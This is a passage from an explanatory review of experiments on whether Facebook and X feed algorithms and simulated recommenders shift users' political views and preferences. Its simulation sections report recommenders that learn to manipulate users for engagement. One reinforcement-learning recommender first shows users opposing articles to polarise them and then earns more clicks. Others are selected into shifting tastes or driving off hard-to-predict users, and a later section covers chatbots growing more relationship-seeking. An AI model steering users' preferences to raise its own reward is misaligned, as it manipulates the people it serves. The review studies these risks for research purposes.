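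In an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Andrew Guess suggested some reasons why switching the algorithm off did not change opinions. Political news made up only about 6 per cent of people's feeds and untrustworthy sources less than 3 per cent, so even after a two-thirds increase, untrustworthy sources made up only about 5 per cent. Many kinds of content changed at once, which made the net effect hard to predict. The study lasted three months, which is long for an experiment but short compared with the decade or more that some participants had already spent on Facebook.

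Two other experiments from the same collaboration share that last limitation. All three took away something that people had been seeing for years. One of the two reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months, and the other removed reshared posts. Neither detectably changed political attitudes, although people who saw no reshared posts became worse at identifying recent news events.

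### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

Meta changed Facebook's algorithm during the trial. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company made 63 "break-glass" changes, which were temporary emergency measures to limit misinformation about voter fraud, and that the 2023 paper did not report them. The control group therefore used an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the trial.

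In a separate Meta dataset of news article views, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24 per cent in the period from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9 per cent lower on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole drop, and lowered the algorithmic feed's share throughout the trial without affecting the chronological feed, then the gap without those changes would have been about 22 per cent (1 − 0.591/0.76). The ordinary algorithm would still have shown people a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large.

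This correction is only rough. The drop overlapped with just over half of the trial, which would make the correction smaller. If election misinformation was surging at the time, the changes may have reduced it by more than the figures show, which would make the correction larger. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Meta has not disclosed when most of the 63 changes took effect.

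Guess and colleagues replied, as they had already said in the original paper, that their results might have been different with another ranking system in place of the chronological feed. That is true, but Bagchi and colleagues were objecting that the other side of the comparison, A in the earlier notation W(A) − W(B), was changing during the measurement. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reported that the journal's editors thought the point serious enough for an editorial.

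The objection weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm has no effect on attitudes, but it isn't evidence of an effect. A later paper from the same collaboration, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), describes an experiment that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent for several months around the election. It also found no measurable effect on attitudes. If removing most of this content made no difference, the smaller amount that the emergency changes removed probably didn't matter much to the average user either. But this experiment took place around the same election, so it too may have started from a feed with unusually little of this content.

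### Two experiments on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Philine Widmer, an economist on the team, explained in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that earlier researchers had only switched algorithms off, for people who might have used them for years.

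In 2023 anyone on X could choose between an algorithmic tab, "For You", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers didn't need the company's help. Through YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and asked which feed each person normally used. 76 per cent were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent were using the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the feeds, and paid people $2.50 to stay on it and complete another survey about seven weeks later. Between July and September 2023, 4,965 people did so.

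That gives two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, about half switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, about half switched it off.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
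| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues combined all their questions about policy and current news into one index. On that index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved people 0.02 s.d. in the same direction, which was indistinguishable from zero.

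Most of the change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with little among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably or to measure the overall effect precisely. If the true effect were half the estimate, the experiment would have detected it less than a third of the time, so the estimate may well be too high.

Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation. The Facebook trial also found no effect on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues had shown that a feed can change it within a week, but they reranked posts specifically based on their hostility. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too settled to change much in seven weeks, whereas opinions about a current investigation or a war are easier to change.

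The results may also differ because of the platforms rather than the direction of the switch. Facebook's algorithm in 2020 showed people less political content than a chronological feed did, and little of the feed was political. About half of the posts on X in this study were political, and the algorithm slightly increased that share. Switching Facebook's algorithm on might not have changed opinions either.

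### Is the asymmetry real?

One effect can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Gauthier and colleagues planned for this by testing whether the two effects were equal and opposite. Their main estimates are enough for a rough version of that test. If switching off exactly reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects on the index would add up to zero. They add up to 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141. The published P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, so the sum is

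0.141 / √(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 2.9 standard errors from zero.

Chance alone would produce a sum that far from zero about once in 250 experiments. The switch-off estimate is also fairly precise, with an interval from roughly −0.03 to +0.06. This interval excludes a leftward shift close in size to the rightward shift from switching on.

Weak compliance is unlikely to explain the difference. About 85 per cent of people said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. Among those who let the researchers check with a browser extension, 89 per cent were on the right feed when they ran it. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, so anyone who lied about complying could dilute an effect but not create one. To shrink a true shift from −0.12 to −0.03, about three-quarters of the people told to switch the algorithm off would have had to ignore the instruction.

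The comparison between the two experiments is more doubtful, because users were randomly assigned to switch feeds or stay, but not to their starting feed. People on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on characteristics like these, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

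Such a trait could produce the asymmetry even if the algorithm had no lasting effect. Suppose people who chose the chronological feed did so because they found viral political posts hard to ignore, while people who stayed with the default scroll past them. Switching the algorithm on would then influence the first group. Switching it off would change little for the second group, because it had never influenced them much.

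The table fits lasting effects quite well. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along and people who had just switched it off. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But there were only about 600 of them, and every switch-on effect is measured against that group. The researchers asked about policy and current events only at the end, so they couldn't check whether this group had already been less conservative on the same questions in July. A large difference in July is unlikely, though, because the groups started out alike in partisanship.

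A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Researchers could put chronological users on the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed for another seven, and then survey everyone. If that half kept their new opinions, the effect would have outlasted the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still meant to be on their assigned feeds, so they did not observe anyone's opinions after the algorithm had been switched on and then off.

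The switch-on participants were also not new to X. Because the algorithmic feed was the default, some of them had probably used it before choosing the other one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid noted that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer, and that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over time. For at least some participants, the paper's "initial exposure" was therefore probably their first seven weeks back on the algorithm.

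### How a few follows could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that people started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them. The activists' posts would then appear whether the algorithm was on or off. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already follow such accounts, and would still follow them after switching it off.

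The content of the feeds gives some support to the first step. Participants used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

The algorithm showed people slightly more conservative content, but they still saw nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. It reduced posts from news organisations much more than it increased conservative content. That reduction could also have affected opinions, if people learned less from reporters and more from activists.

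To check the second step, the researchers obtained the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Of these participants, 556 had started on the chronological feed. Those who then switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who did not, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32). Switching it on did not significantly increase the number of liberal accounts they followed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on which kinds of account people followed.

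The best evidence comes from comparing volunteers' chronological feeds, which depend only on whom a person follows and what those accounts post. At the end of the experiment, the extension saved this feed for every volunteer, including those who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in it from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60 per cent) higher for those who switched the algorithm on than for those who did not. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. The researchers found no such differences before the experiment, and switching the algorithm off did not produce any.

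A small change in whom people follow can produce a rise of 60 per cent because a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts the most. If someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and 15 of them are conservative, conservative posts make up 15 per cent of the feed. Following one more conservative account, an activist who posts 12 times a day, raises that share to 24 per cent (27/112).

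The size of the effect is still uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points around the estimate of 9.0. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the full sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed.

The experiment also doesn't show that the new follows changed anyone's opinions. The researchers measured follows and opinions at the end, so people may have followed activists because viral posts had already persuaded them. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that the follows explain the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues claim only that they help to explain it. They cite some indirect support from experiments in which people quit a platform, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the algorithm. Quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Quitting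 during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance.

### A new preference or a new menu?

Following an account is a lasting choice that could reflect a changed preference or, equally, a lasting change in the menu of posts the person sees. For example, someone who has always enjoyed conservative commentary might first come across a particular activist in the algorithmic feed and follow them. In the odds formula w × p/q, only p has risen, and it stays high after the algorithm is switched off because the person has no reason to unfollow the activist.

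Exposure alone seems not to have determined whom people followed. The algorithm raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 percentage points and from conservative activists by 2.8, yet people who switched it on followed more of the conservative activists but not more of the liberal ones. Their tastes may have moved to the right, or they may already have been following the liberal activists they liked, so the new ones they found were conservative. The second explanation is plausible in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, but the data can't rule out the first.

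Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by offering both groups a test menu of posts from liberal and conservative accounts that nobody in either group had seen before. At the end of the experiment, they could also ask some people for permission to restore their following lists to what they had been in July, then watch what those people did. People who wanted more conservative commentary would presumably look for the missing accounts or similar ones, while people who had merely left the accounts on their lists might not notice that they were gone.

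Either way, changing what people see could matter a great deal. If an algorithm adds an activist to someone's feed for the next five years, it may slowly change that person's opinions, and later their tastes too. Gauthier and colleagues have good evidence that switching X's algorithm on changed attitudes in 2023, and reasonable evidence that it also changed what those people would see if it were later switched off. It is still unclear whether it changed what they wanted to see.

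### Effects that reach both groups

Both trials compare individuals who share a platform with hundreds of millions of other people. This comparison measures an algorithm's full effect only if one person's outcome doesn't depend on which feed everyone else uses. On a social network it does depend on that, because users write the posts that appear in one another's feeds.

Ranking rewards some posts over others, so people learn what to write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone, and that experiments on individual beliefs miss it. Kevin Munger, who had analysed YouTube in terms of supply and demand, made a similar argument about the Facebook trial in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*. He says that audience feedback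 to content producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that the trial could alter neither that feedback nor the platform's history.

Suppose that 10 per cent of posts are hostile on a network with only chronological feeds. The network introduces an algorithm that picks out the most engaging posts, which favours hostile ones. After a few years writers have adapted, and 20 per cent of what they post is hostile. Hostile posts make up 25 per cent of what the algorithm's users see. Researchers move a few thousand of these users back to a chronological feed, where the share falls to 20 per cent, and report that the algorithm adds 5 percentage points. But users who still have the algorithm see 15 points more than they would if the network had never introduced it.

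| | Hostile posts in a chronological feed | Hostile posts in an algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Network that never had the algorithm | 10% | – |
| Network after years with the algorithm | 20% | 25% |

The trial compares the two figures in the bottom row. That comparison is the right one for a user deciding which tab to open, but not for a government deciding whether to allow the algorithm at all. If the extra hostility had changed people's preferences over those years, it would have changed them in both groups, and the trial would show no difference.

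People also influence one another directly. Someone on a chronological feed may pick up opinions, on or off the platform, from friends, colleagues and favourite journalists who use the algorithmic one. This makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the point about writers' incentives in response to Guess and colleagues' null result, but it also applies to X, where chronological users were reading posts that people had written for an audience on the algorithm. So the 0.12 s.d. may leave out part of the effect of X's algorithm.

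Companies have the same problem when they test a new recommender. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, who work at the games company Roblox, compare the effect a company wants to know with the one it measures. In simplified form, if A is the old system and B the new one:

effect of a full launch = Y(B, when everyone uses B) − Y(A, when everyone uses A)

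effect in a small trial = Y(B, when nearly everyone uses A) − Y(A, when nearly everyone uses A)

Here Y is an outcome such as time spent. In a small trial, B usually learns from data that A's users produced. The videos or games that B would promote don't reach enough people to become popular, and creators have no reason to adapt to a system that reaches 1 per cent of their audience. For these reasons, Zheng and Zhao expect small trials to understate B's effect.

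Zheng and Zhao give two examples. In the first, a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise each item, showed no significant benefit in trials before each of two launches, but use rose after both. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and that the recommender then gave more exposure to whatever had done well. In the second, changes to ranking had consistently larger benefits after launch than in trials. They report no figures, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up anything else that changed in the meantime, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

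A small trial could lead a company to reject a good product, but it could also make a harmful recommender look harmless to someone looking for preference shifts. A recommender that would draw people towards extreme videos if it served everyone might have few such videos to offer while it serves 1 per cent of users, because nobody is making them for it yet.

Zheng and Zhao suggest either training each version only on data from its own group, which is expensive, or increasing the new system's share of users in stages. If the measured effect grows as that share rises from 1 to 50 per cent, the small trial's estimate was probably too low. Neither method fully accounts for creators, who post for both groups at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials of individuals can't settle questions about whole societies, and recommends combining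 them with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do.

A platform could also randomise whole countries, so that creators and their audiences mostly got the same system. But it would then be comparing perhaps 40 countries instead of 40,000 people, and an election or a war in two or three of them could hide the effect. Posts also cross borders, so people in countries without the algorithm would still see some posts written to suit it.

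## Can a shift be predicted before deployment, and can it be shown that the system pursues it?

The Facebook and X trials tested algorithms that people had been using for years. A company about to release a new recommender has no such users to study. It could start with a small trial, but that would expose real people to any harm, might take months to reveal slow changes, and can understate the effect of a full launch. Simulation is meant to give an earlier answer by testing the recommender on a model of its users.

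### Predicting preferences from past choices

Researchers have often written the rules for how simulated users change by hand. Carroll and colleagues proposed learning them from a platform's own records, in four steps:

1. Train a model of users on past menus and choices. Given someone's history, the model estimates what they now prefer, and training adjusts it until those preferences would explain their next choice.
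2. Run the new recommender on the model. The recommender offers a menu, the model picks an item and updates its estimate of the person's preferences, and the cycle repeats.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with a set of changes judged to be safe.
4. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe changes.

The first step needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that

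chance of choosing an item ∝ its share of the menu × e^(β × the item's value to the user)

where a higher β means that people pick what they value more consistently. This is the odds formula w × p/q in another form, with w = e^(β × the difference in value between two items). It is also why the method needs records of menus as well as clicks.

For the third step, the paper suggests two standards for safe preferences. One is the user's initial preferences, a very crude standard by the paper's own account, because people's tastes change for all sorts of reasons. The other is the preferences the same user would have developed with a recommender that picks at random. To measure a departure, take the items the user chose under the new recommender and subtract what they would have been worth to that user with the safe preferences from what they are worth now. If someone now gets 8 points of value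 from gambling videos that would have been worth 1 point to them after months of random recommendations, the departure is 7 points.

"Safe" is only a convention here. If a recommender led someone to love opera, that change would also count as a departure, and Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will penalise some harmless systems.

### What the simulated recommenders did

Tests of the method used simulated users, because nobody knows real people's true preferences. These users followed a rule from economics in which people partly choose their own tastes, drifting towards those they expect the available items to satisfy while still caring about what they like now. The simulation also made users with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

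The short-horizon recommender maximised immediate engagement, and the long-horizon one used reinforcement learning to maximise the total over time. These are the average totals when the researchers trained on the simulated users directly and knew how their preferences changed:

| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value by their initial preferences | Value by their random-menu preferences |
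|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but with items that would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. The users all started with similar tastes, and it moved them to another narrow range of tastes far from the first. The short-horizon recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly. The penalty kept users much closer to both standards but reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though it could matter to a company that sells advertising.

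In practice, a company would have only the learned model of its users, and that model overestimated the last-column score of the worst system, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, at +2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. The model still correctly ranked that recommender below the penalised one. On this evidence, the method might help a company choose between two recommenders, but it would not be enough to certify that either is safe.

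Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users, and that real settings may differ.

### The incentive to change users

Suppose a recommender will show 30 articles to someone who clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Showing only left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks. Now suppose that seeing eight right-wing articles annoys this person so much that they then click on 75 per cent of left-wing ones. Showing eight right-wing articles and then 22 left-wing ones would get an average of 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks.

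A system that maximises total clicks therefore gets more clicks by first showing this person what they like least. This is a simple example of Russell's argument. A system that maximises only the next click would never do this, because a 10 per cent chance of a click is worse than a 40 per cent chance. It might still change the person by showing them a long run of left-wing articles, but it would not give up any clicks to do so.

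Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would find such a strategy by itself. They simulated five kinds of user, including one with the click rates above, and each user received 30 recommendations. Whenever the recommender showed a user articles from the opposing side, the user became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The recommender used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action.

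The recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' politics. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles, once they had become more left-wing. It used the same strategy for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It could not usefully polarise centrists, so it showed them articles that matched their initial tastes.

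However, the gain was small. Similar rewards were earned by a crude alternative that recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to whichever source had done best. About a third of its random articles would have come from the opposing side, so it will also have polarised users a little. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a milder one would have done nearly as well.

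They also say that a system pursues a shift, or exploits "user tampering", if in some situation it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change preferences. This definition separates tampering from exploration. A recommender might show someone a right-wing article to find out whether they like it, but it would also do that if recommendations could not change preferences.

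In a simulation, researchers can switch off the rule that changes users' preferences to create a comparison world where those preferences stay fixed, but nobody can make a real platform's users immune to influence. A company could train a copy of its recommender on simulated users with fixed tastes and compare it with the original, but the result would depend on how realistic those users were.

### Why a short horizon is not a guarantee

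A company might try to remove the incentive to shift users' preferences by rewarding its recommender only for immediate results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that other parts of the training can make this fail.

In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns one point more in the next. A program trained only on the current round's reward should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, much as the polarising recommender did.

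Simple short-horizon programs almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from immediate rewards, but those that happened to cooperate ended up in better situations, scored higher and got copied.

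Q-learning sometimes failed even without this outer selection process. In three of five runs, a program that was supposed to ignore the future cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the reward for cooperating in the round before. It therefore overestimated the immediate benefit of cooperating.

A company that tests several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement is also running an outer selection process, though a much slower one. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but the same logic could apply. A version that happens to make users easier to please will have an advantage by the end of the month, even if every version was trained only to get the next click.

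They also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article made users more interested in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. This happened only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. The researchers had programmed the users to change, so the finding is that the training method increased the change.

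The recommender could also become more accurate by losing the users who were hard to predict, because users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. On a real platform, this would look like a large shift in the average user's tastes even if no individual had changed, so anyone measuring such a shift needs to track the users who leave.

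Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each program between copies of the environment, so that it did not benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

These experiments show that systems trained with certain methods can learn to change users when they have an opportunity to. They are not evidence that YouTube's system or any other platform's has done so. Showing that would require access to the system's training and good evidence about how its users change.

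### Narrower feeds, with and without a change in taste

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* shows how a loop could keep strengthening tastes without any long-term planning. In its model, a recommender gives each item a score s for a particular user, and predicts from s how likely the user is to enjoy the item. The true chance is slightly different:

true chance = predicted chance + γ × α × r(s)

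Here γ is how easily the user is influenced, α keeps the result between 0 and 1, and r(s) is positive for items with positive scores and negative for the rest. With γ = 0.2, a user whom the system expects to like an item 70 per cent of the time will like it about 76 per cent of the time. Once the system has learned this and predicts 76 per cent, the true figure has risen to about 79 per cent, so the prediction keeps lagging behind the user's preference.

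The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the items, this process has no stable resting point. In simulations, the recommender suggested more and more of a rare kind of content to users who started with some liking for it, even when it made up only 0.1 per cent of the catalogue. Slowing the recommender's learning reduced the effect.

The same paper reports an experiment on Facebook's video recommender, published in 2021. The researchers found users who were shown borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, in more than 25 per cent of their videos in a week. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. Over three weeks the first group saw progressively fewer of the videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 per cent overall.

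This is useful evidence that Facebook could show less of this content without losing engagement. It doesn't show that the recommender had amplified anyone's preference for it, since the researchers measured only what people saw and how much they interacted. If anything, the result counts slightly against the model, because people who had come to want more and more of these videos should have interacted less when the videos disappeared. Perhaps the recommender had overestimated how much people liked the videos.

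A simulated feed can also narrow when tastes don't change at all. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave 100 simulated users fixed preferences and compared six recommenders, one of which recommended at random and one of which knew exactly what each user would value. They measured how alike two users' behaviour was with the Jaccard index:

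similarity = items both users consumed ÷ items either user consumed

If two people each watch ten videos and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or about 0.33. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, similar users became slightly more alike, then returned to the level seen under the ideal recommender. When they retrained the recommenders at every step on users' latest choices, users became more alike than was good for them under every system except the random one. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

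A platform whose users increasingly watch the same things may be changing their tastes, or it may just be learning from data that its own recommendations produced. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what they recommended alongside what users did. These records would also provide the menus that Carroll and colleagues' method needs.

### Two rules that predict opposite changes

The main objection to predicting preference shifts by simulation is that the answer depends on the assumed rule for how preferences change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, set out several such rules based on psychology experiments. Two of them are:

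- Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often. After each recommendation, new preference = old preference + γ × (what was shown − old preference).
- Hedonic adaptation: people's enjoyment returns to a personal baseline. After each recommendation, new preference = old preference + γ × (baseline − old preference).

Only the first formula includes what the recommender shows. Suppose someone's interest in sport is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, their baseline is 0.2, and γ is 0.1. One recommender shows them only sport (1) and another shows them none (0).

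| Recommendations so far | Mere exposure, only sport | Mere exposure, no sport | Hedonic adaptation, either recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

A feed full of sport raises a user's interest in sport under mere exposure and lowers it under hedonic adaptation. The preference shift, W(A) − W(B), is about 0.65 after ten recommendations in the first case and exactly zero in the second.

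Both rules have some experimental support. In one study that Curmei and colleagues cite, people rated the proportions of an invented product about 0.2 points more attractive on a seven-point scale each extra time they saw a picture of it. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. These experiments lasted seconds or days, so they are weak evidence about which effect is stronger after a year on YouTube. Curmei and colleagues also did not test their formulas on platform data.

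They criticise the user models in two of the simulations above. They argue that Carroll and colleagues borrowed a theory of chosen preferences without discussing whether it describes people using a recommender. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, the system's estimate of a user directly changes the user's true preferences, although real people can respond only to what the system shows them.

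The choice of rule also affects whether anyone could detect a recommender pursuing a shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that right-wing articles push left-wing users further left. Under mere exposure, the same articles would make those users more interested in right-wing content, and the easiest way to strengthen their taste for left-wing articles would be to show them left-wing articles. A short-horizon recommender would do that anyway, so a recommender pursuing the shift would make much the same recommendations to these users, with no loss of clicks to reveal the difference.

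Carroll and colleagues' method partly avoids the objection by learning how preferences change from data. But old data may not distinguish between the two rules. Suppose the previous recommender always gave each person a mix of content that matched their baseline. What was shown would then equal the baseline, so both rules would fit the records equally well. Yet for a new feed of nothing but sport, they would predict 0.83 and 0.30 after ten recommendations. More records from the same recommender wouldn't help, but records from many different recommenders or from occasional random menus would. Carroll and colleagues trained their model on data from a mixture of recommenders, and expect that real platforms could do the same.

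### Do simulated users change as people do?

Since about 2023, many researchers have replaced hand-written rules with language models that simulate users. They no longer have to write a psychological rule themselves, but they still have to check whether people respond to repetition as the language model does. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) reports that the effects of repetition in simulated social media depend on which language model the researchers use.

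Most checks so far have compared how simulated and real users behave at a single point in time. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people who used an AI assistant for the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the real ones, complained less when things went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. A simulation with these flaws could easily miss the few unusual people most at risk of radicalisation.

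Better prompts may not be enough to make simulated users behave like real ones. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Changing the prompt altered these averages, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's weights worked better. *Mirroring Users* (2025) similarly found that training simulators on real users' feedback brought the simulators' choices closer to people's.

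Evidence about change over time is scarcer and less encouraging. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tracked real users' interests over three months and compared them with those of an existing set of synthetic users. On the paper's measure, the average rate of change was 0.63 for real users and 0.17 for synthetic users, whose interests also changed in more abrupt steps. A company that relied on such synthetic users might conclude that its recommender hardly affects anyone. The comparison is imperfect, because the synthetic data came from a project on long-term memory and real users' interests may partly reflect what platforms showed them.

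*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes a further problem with simulated trials. In principle, researchers can give the same simulated user two different recommenders and observe both W(A) and W(B), which is impossible with a real person. But a short description such as "a 40-year-old teacher who likes sport" fits many people, and the language model fills in the rest during the trial. If one version of the teacher gets a feed full of betting tips and the other gets match reports, the model may end up simulating two different teachers. The paper found that traits that should have been fixed before the experiment differed between treatments. Specifying more of the relevant traits at the start reduced the problem.

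*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) is more optimistic. Its simulated users have a realistic daily life as well as a list of tastes, which made their choices more like real people's. The researchers also compared those choices with results from real food-recommendation trials. Still, predicting which restaurant suggestions will get more clicks this week is much easier than predicting what people will want to eat next year.

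A test of the second ability would need a randomised trial that lasted for months and ended by offering both groups the same menu. Before seeing the results, the modellers would use their simulated users to predict the difference between the groups' choices. The trial would have to be unpublished when they made the prediction, because a language model might have been trained on reports of an older one.

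## Can the same designs be used on chatbots?

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing them from a catalogue. It can still be an optimising system, because companies can train it to raise a score such as the share of replies that get a thumbs-up. Since 2025, several research groups have run three- or four-week randomised trials of chatbots. Some groups asked participants what they wanted both before and after the trial, which few of the feed experiments did.

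### What replaces the menu?

The odds formula w × p/q needs a list of the items on offer, and a conversation has no such list. The chatbot could have written countless other replies, and two people who start with the same question soon have different conversations.

A user's wants are also harder to separate from the system's influence. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job may work out what they want over twenty messages. If they end by asking for help with a resignation letter, that request partly reflects the chatbot's earlier replies. Researchers therefore can't treat a record of requests as a list of preferences the user had before the conversation.

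People still choose between a few options outside the conversation, such as whether to talk to a chatbot or a friend, or which of two chatbots to use. Most of the evidence about preferences concerns these choices. This evidence can show whether using a chatbot makes people want to use one more, but not whether using one changes what they want from a job or a marriage.

### Scripts, transcripts and logs

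The bot audit is the easiest design to use on chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave the same 100 prompts to 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year. Collecting one reply per prompt kept the test identical for every model. In a longer exchange, the result would also depend on how the scripted user answered.

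Like the YouTube audits, such tests describe the system and not its users. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, asked three language models to recommend films or songs based on a person's history. They then added one sentence, such as a statement that the user was female, and compared the two lists. They call the change in the list "preference drift", but they used existing records of film ratings and music listening, so the study could not have changed anyone's preferences. Most of the change in the lists was not caused by the added sentence either. On a scale where 0 means identical lists, one model's film recommendations differed by 0.57 when the researchers added the sentence and by 0.50 when they only reworded the request.

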